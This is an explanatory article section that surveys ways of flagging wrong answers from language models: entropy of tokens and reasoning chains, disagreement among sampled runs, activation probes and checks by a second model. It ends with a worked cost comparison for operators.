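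In the same data, wrong solutions had lower entropy on problems the model usually got wrong than on problems it usually got right. Chain entropy is therefore better at catching occasional errors than errors the model makes nearly every time.

Ding and colleagues used entropy to decide where to rewrite a solution. Their program finds the token with the highest entropy, looks for a sharp rise in entropy just before it, and has the model write a new ending from there. Adding these rewrites to a method that rewrites from random places raised accuracy on MATH500 from 72.6% to 77.6%.

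### Why studies of chain entropy disagree

In *ERR+*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied drops in entropy from one token to the next. On AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, they found that correct solutions had larger and more frequent drops than wrong ones. They turned this into a training reward, the sum of the drops divided by the logarithm of the reasoning's length.

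The total drop in entropy doesn't show how quickly a model becomes certain. The drops in the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 total 2, while those in 1, 0.5, 0, 0 total only 1, although the second sequence settles sooner. Jiang and colleagues give the reward only for right answers and caution that a drop doesn't show that a step is correct. Their main comparison pools all the problems, so more of the right solutions come from easier ones.

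Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, got a less encouraging result on the same 30 problems. Token entropy fell at similar rates in right and wrong solutions from two models. One was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for which mean entropy had an AUROC of 0.746 on MATH500.

Problem difficulty may explain the difference. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at most 17% of the AIME24 problems, so most of its wrong solutions were probably to problems it nearly always fails. On MATH500, errors on such problems had the lowest entropy. The result also doesn't rule out a difference in the mean, because two curves can fall at the same rate while one stays above the other.

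A model's training may also affect how well entropy flags its errors. *Think Just Enough* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) measured mean token entropy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. In three recent models with strong reasoning training, wrong answers had higher entropy than right ones by 0.72 to 0.82 standard deviations. If the entropies were normally distributed with equal spread, the AUROCs would be about 0.70. For Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, the gap was only 0.19 standard deviations and wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.23). Under the same assumptions, its AUROC would be about 0.55.

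Sharma and Chopra conclude that the signal emerges from advanced training and is absent from standard models, but one model is weak evidence for that. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Kim and colleagues class as a standard model, showed the signal clearly on MATH500. So an operator can't tell from a model's type whether chain entropy will work and has to test it on that model.

Chain entropy requires probabilities for the reasoning tokens, which many commercial models don't return. But a short list of likely tokens at each step may be enough. When Sharma and Chopra reduced the list from 20 tokens to 5 for one model on GPQA Diamond, the gap in chain entropy between right and wrong answers shrank only from 0.60 to 0.57 standard deviations.

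### The answer alone or the whole reply

In *Don't Blink*, Raghu and Pandev (2026) tested three reasoning models that accept images, using 300 questions from each of HallusionBench, MathVista (mathematics with diagrams) and MMMU-Pro (expert-level science and engineering). On the same replies, they compared the average entropy over the whole reply with the average over only the text after the reasoning. The second average is close to answer-time entropy but not identical, because that text can contain more than an option letter.

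The table gives the difference in entropy between wrong and right answers, in standard deviations. High entropy can flag likely errors only if this difference is positive, meaning that wrong answers had higher entropy.

| Model | Test | Whole reply | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | HallusionBench | 1.46 | 0.54 |
| | MathVista | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| | MMMU-Pro | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | HallusionBench | 1.01 | −0.03 |
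| | MathVista | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| | MMMU-Pro | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | HallusionBench | 0.90 | −0.83 |
| | MathVista | 1.04 | −0.15 |
| | MMMU-Pro | 0.79 | −0.25 |

Whole-reply entropy was significantly higher for wrong answers in all nine cases, with AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.85, while answer-only entropy was significantly higher for them in only three. For GLM on HallusionBench, answer-only entropy was significantly lower for wrong answers, so a flag based on it would have tended to mark correct answers as likely errors.

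These results exclude replies that never finished, including 125 of Qwen3-VL-2B's 300 replies on MMMU-Pro. An operator would have to handle those separately.

A threshold that works for one kind of question also may not work for another. For Qwen3-VL-2B, wrong answers on MathVista had an average whole-reply entropy of 0.576 bits, and right answers on MMMU-Pro averaged 0.582. A threshold low enough to flag a typical MathVista error would flag roughly half of the right answers on MMMU-Pro.

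### Entropy over the course of reasoning

Token entropy includes uncertainty about wording. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, avoided this by measuring uncertainty about the final answer. Qwen2.5-7B wrote one solution to each of 300 word problems from GSM8K. After every step, Zhao had the model finish the solution five times and calculated the entropy of the five answers. A solution passed if this entropy never rose by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next.

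The table shows how this could work on the question about the 20 lamps, where the correct answer is 12. The sampled answers are invented.

| | First solution: five answers | Entropy | Second solution: five answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | 12, 12, 12, 15, 16 | 0.95 | 15, 15, 15, 15, 12 | 0.50 |
| After step 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 15 | 0.50 | 15, 15, 15, 12, 12 | 0.67 |
| After step 3 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 0 | 15, 15, 15, 15, 15 | 0 |

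Both solutions end with an entropy of zero. The second fails the test because its entropy rose after step 2, when the model briefly gave more weight to the correct answer.

In the experiment, 221 solutions passed and 79 failed. Of the solutions that passed, 68.8% were correct, compared with 46.8% of those that failed and 63.0% overall. Answering only the questions whose solutions passed, 73.7% of the total, raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points. Selecting the same number of questions by lowest final-step entropy raised accuracy by only 2.2 points. Selecting them by the total fall in entropy from start to finish did not help.

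As an error flag, the test caught 42 of the 111 wrong solutions but also flagged 37 of the 189 right ones. The 69 errors it missed include any in which all five completions gave the same wrong answer at every step, because the entropy then stays at zero and never rises.

The test's advantage over simpler measures also depends on coverage. When Zhao averaged the error rate across all coverage levels, the result was almost the same for this test (0.311), final-step entropy (0.313) and preferring shorter solutions (0.310).

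When Zhao ran the test on all 1,319 GSM8K questions, 93.2% of the solutions that passed were right, compared with 81.7% of the others. Overall accuracy was about 90%, far above the same model's 63.0% on the sample of 300. That difference is too large to be due to chance, so some other part of the setup probably changed, and the 5.8-point gain on the sample may not be typical. On the full set, the gain was 3.7 points at 68% coverage. On MATH-500, only 27% of solutions passed, and more than a third of those were wrong.

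Zhao puts the total at about 1,500 tokens per question, including 235 for the original solution. This figure is partly an estimate. If all of the roughly 25 completions ran to their 150-token limit, the total would be about 3,900.

Running the whole question again worked at least as well as the step-by-step test and used a little over half as many tokens. Zhao also ranked questions by how well three full runs agreed, which took a measured 831 tokens per question. At the same coverage, accuracy was 70.6%, compared with 68.8% for the step-by-step test, a difference of only four questions out of 221.

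### Sampled-answer entropy

Repeated runs don't require access to token probabilities or written reasoning, so they work with almost any model. The operator asks the same question several times with random sampling, extracts the final answers, and calculates their entropy. The most common answer becomes the model's answer. That entropy can reveal uncertainty that is invisible at the answer step of any single run, as in the earlier example of ten runs.

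Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, tested this with five runs on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model received 50 GSM8K problems, 50 multiple-choice MMLU questions and 30 formatting instructions, such as listing three colours as a JSON array, for a total of 520 combinations of model and prompt.

| | Number | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five answers the same | 421 | 40 (9.5%) |
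| Some disagreement | 99 | 61 (61.6%) |

Any disagreement was a strong warning. The AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The AUROC was 0.96 for the format instructions, 0.68 for GSM8K and 0.66 for MMLU. The 0.96 has little practical meaning because the entropy was calculated from the pass or fail results of a program that checked whether each reply followed the instruction. An operator who had such a program could use those results directly. The GSM8K figure is more relevant to reasoning, but the four models made only 12 errors in total on it, so its margin of error is about ±0.17.

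Arana and colleagues also report that redoing the 99 unstable answers with step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 80.6% to 92.3%, which is what accuracy would be if all 99 new answers were correct. They report 100% accuracy after redoing all 520 answers. Perfect results are implausible for these models on MMLU, so these figures are best treated as an upper limit.

Stopping early when the runs agree can save tokens. Zhao simulated a rule that starts with two runs and adds more, up to five, only if they disagree. It stopped after two runs on 78% of the questions and used 674 tokens per question on average. But two runs are more likely than five to agree on a wrong answer by chance.

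### Errors that repeat

In Arana and colleagues' experiment, 40 of the 101 errors were cases where all five samples gave the same wrong answer. Sampled-answer entropy is zero in these cases, so no threshold can separate them from right answers that were also the same in all five samples.

More runs help with some errors but not others. The table shows how often all runs would agree on a wrong answer if the model gives that answer with a fixed probability on each run.

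| Probability of the wrong answer in one run | All 5 runs agree on it | All 20 runs agree on it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | less than 0.1% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

More runs also produce more disagreement on questions the model usually gets right. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 runs will give a different answer. An operator who increases the number of runs therefore has to tolerate some disagreement, or the check will flag nearly everything.

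Changing the prompt between runs might expose an error that random sampling doesn't. The operator could reorder the options, reword the question or ask for a different method. This isn't guaranteed to work, since the car-wash error persisted under all five of Jo's system prompts.

Kim and colleagues instead cut off wrong solutions from two Qwen3 base models at various points and added a short expression of doubt, such as "Wait, is that correct?", before letting the model continue. The model then reached the right answer in about 15% of cases. When they cut a solution at 90% of its length and added nothing, the model almost never reached the right answer.

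The experiment used only wrong solutions, so it doesn't show how often the same prompt would make a correct solution wrong. It could do so, because when reasoning models raised doubts unprompted, their reasoning up to that point was correct about three quarters of the time. An operator could still use the added doubt as a test by flagging any question where it changes the answer.

### Probes on internal activations

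An activation probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal state whether its answer is wrong. To train one, the operator runs the model on labelled questions and saves the internal state at a fixed position, such as the last token of the reasoning. A common choice of classifier is logistic regression:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the saved state, a list of several thousand numbers, and training finds the weights w and the constant b. Once trained, the probe takes almost no compute to run, but it requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

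A probe of the model's internal activations could detect uncertainty that doesn't show in the output probabilities. Li and colleagues' tests with attention heads suggest that a model's activations can contain support for the right continuation even when its output assigns nearly all the probability to a wrong one.

But a probe can't find information the model never computed. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probes that Wang and colleagues trained did far worse on MathQA than on the recall questions in SciQ. Those probes predicted the correct letter rather than whether the model would be wrong, but the result suggests that probes may be weakest on reasoning questions, where they are most needed.

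Probes can also fail on new kinds of question. Raghu and Pandev trained classifiers on one image test and applied them to another. Some classifiers used only whole-reply entropy, and others also used how much the model attended to the image. Adding attention improved the AUROC in 4 of 18 cases, and for GLM it lowered the average AUROC by 0.06.

A classifier trained on one test learned a rule that was wrong for the other, apparently because low attention to the image means different things on the two tests. On MMMU-Pro, confident answers given with little attention to the image were wrong more often than other confident answers. On MathVista they weren't, perhaps because a model can read the numbers off a diagram once and then calculate without it.

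With several thousand inputs and a few hundred labelled answers, a probe can also fit its training data perfectly by chance. The operator should therefore penalise large weights during training and measure the AUROC on questions not used in training. If the system will receive several kinds of question, it is worth leaving one kind out of the training data to test how well the probe works on it.

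Zhao describes two more elaborate uses of internal states. Thought Calibration (2025) uses lightweight probes to decide when a model can stop reasoning. CRV (2026) examines the computations behind each reasoning step. Zhao reports that CRV is more accurate than checks based on sampling, but it requires substantial computation.

### Independent verification

Independent verification compares the answer with one obtained separately. It is the only check here that can catch an error when the model is certain of its answer and would repeat it every time, as long as the second solution doesn't contain the same mistake.

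A model's judgment of its own answer is not an independent check, and it did badly in Zhao's tests. Qwen2.5-7B received each question with its proposed answer and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The 73.7% of answers it rated highest were 62.4% accurate, slightly below the 63.0% for all answers. Using a yes-or-no judgment instead gave 63.3%. The verdicts took only a few tokens, so the model had no room to redo the calculation and was in effect directly answering a reasoning-heavy question.

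A second solution should start from the question alone, because a verifier that sees the first answer may accept it too easily, especially if that answer is presented as the verifier's own. Having a second model rate the doubt in a response, as Tao and colleagues did, doesn't verify the answer, because that model doesn't solve the question.

Running code can catch calculation errors. In the cinema example, a program that computes 14 × 23 − 57 returns 265, which contradicts the model's answer of 255. But someone still has to check that the program does the right calculation. If a model leaves out the broken lamps, it may write a program that takes a quarter off 20 and correctly returns 15 without accounting for them.

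Kim and colleagues argue that tool results can expose errors a model wouldn't detect by itself, because a contradictory result prompts a correction even if the model showed no uncertainty. They present this as a theoretical extension and leave testing to future work.

A second model can also catch mistakes in setting up a problem. Its value depends on how often it makes the same mistake as the first. Suppose the first model gets 200 of 1,000 four-option questions wrong, and the second model is also wrong 20% of the time. If the second model's errors were unrelated to the first's and spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would repeat the first model's wrong answer on about 13 of the 200 questions, and the check would miss those errors. If the same misleading patterns caused errors in both models, and the second repeated 60% of the first's wrong answers, the check would miss 120.

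Two models with the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly as verifiers. Models from different companies may share fewer mistakes, but they train on much of the same public text, so the operator should measure how often they make the same mistakes. When the models disagree, someone still has to determine which is right.

### A decision procedure

An operator can choose between these checks by testing them on a few hundred questions:

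1. Collect questions from the intended use, find the correct answers, and label each question as a knowledge question or a reasoning-heavy one.
2. Run the model with the same prompt and reasoning settings it will have in use. Record answer-time entropy and, if possible, chain entropy.
3. For each group, calculate the AUROC and the confident-error rate, which is the share of unflagged answers that are wrong.
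4. Keep the entropy flag for a group if it finds clearly more errors than checking the same number of answers at random, and if the confident-error rate is acceptable.
5. For the other group, test costlier checks on the same labelled questions and choose one.

Suppose an operator labels 400 questions and is willing to accept a confident-error rate of 10%. All the numbers in this example are invented.

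| | Knowledge | Reasoning-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 60 |
| AUROC of answer-time entropy | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 18 | 12 |
| Right answers flagged | 17 | 14 |
| Errors found by checking as many at random | about 5 | about 8 |
| Confident-error rate | 12 of 165 (7%) | 48 of 174 (28%) |

The flag is useful for the knowledge questions, where it finds more than three times as many errors as random checking. For the reasoning-heavy questions, it is barely better than random checking, and the confident-error rate is far too high. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because with an AUROC of 0.58, the operator would have to review most of the answers to find most of the errors.

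With a sample of this size, the margin on each AUROC is about ±0.10, so the difference between the groups is clear, but the flag could be useless for reasoning-heavy questions. The true confident-error rate for knowledge questions could be anywhere from about 4% to 12%, so an operator with a strict limit of 10% would need more labelled questions.

The operator then tests two other checks on the 200 reasoning-heavy questions. Disagreement among five runs flags 36 of the 60 errors and 21 of the 140 right answers, which leaves a confident-error rate of 17% (24 of 143 unflagged answers). Disagreement with a second model flags 48 of the errors and also 21 right answers, which leaves a rate of 9% (12 of 131), so only this check meets the limit.

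Now suppose the next 1,000 questions are 600 knowledge questions and 400 reasoning-heavy ones, with the same error rates. The model would get 210 wrong. The last row assumes that, on knowledge questions, the second model would disagree with 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones.

| Plan | Extra solutions | Answers to review | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy flag for all questions | 0 | 157 | 78 | 132 |
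| Flag for knowledge, five runs for reasoning | 1,600 | 219 | 126 | 84 |
| Flag for knowledge, second model for reasoning | 400 | 243 | 150 | 60 |
| Second model for all questions | 1,000 | 261 | 168 | 42 |

On the reasoning-heavy questions in this example, the second model takes less compute and works better than repeated runs. That result depends on the invented rates, and a second model that shared more of the first one's errors could easily do worse.

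For knowledge questions, replacing the flag with the second model takes 600 extra solutions and 18 extra reviews, and catches 18 more errors. If a solution costs $0.20 and a review costs $2, this costs $156, or about $9 for each additional error caught. The operator should keep the flag if a missed error costs less than that and replace it if a missed error costs more.

The example also assumes that the operator can tell the two kinds of question apart as they arrive. A model can sort them, but it will make mistakes. If it sent 40 of the 400 reasoning-heavy questions to the entropy flag, about 12 of those answers would be wrong, and the flag would catch two or three of them. The second model would have caught nine or ten.

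Even the best plan misses 42 errors. The operator can estimate the number of missed errors by periodically checking a random sample of unflagged answers, which can also show when the questions have changed. When the model changes, the operator should repeat the whole test, because a new version can have a different confident-error rate at the same threshold.
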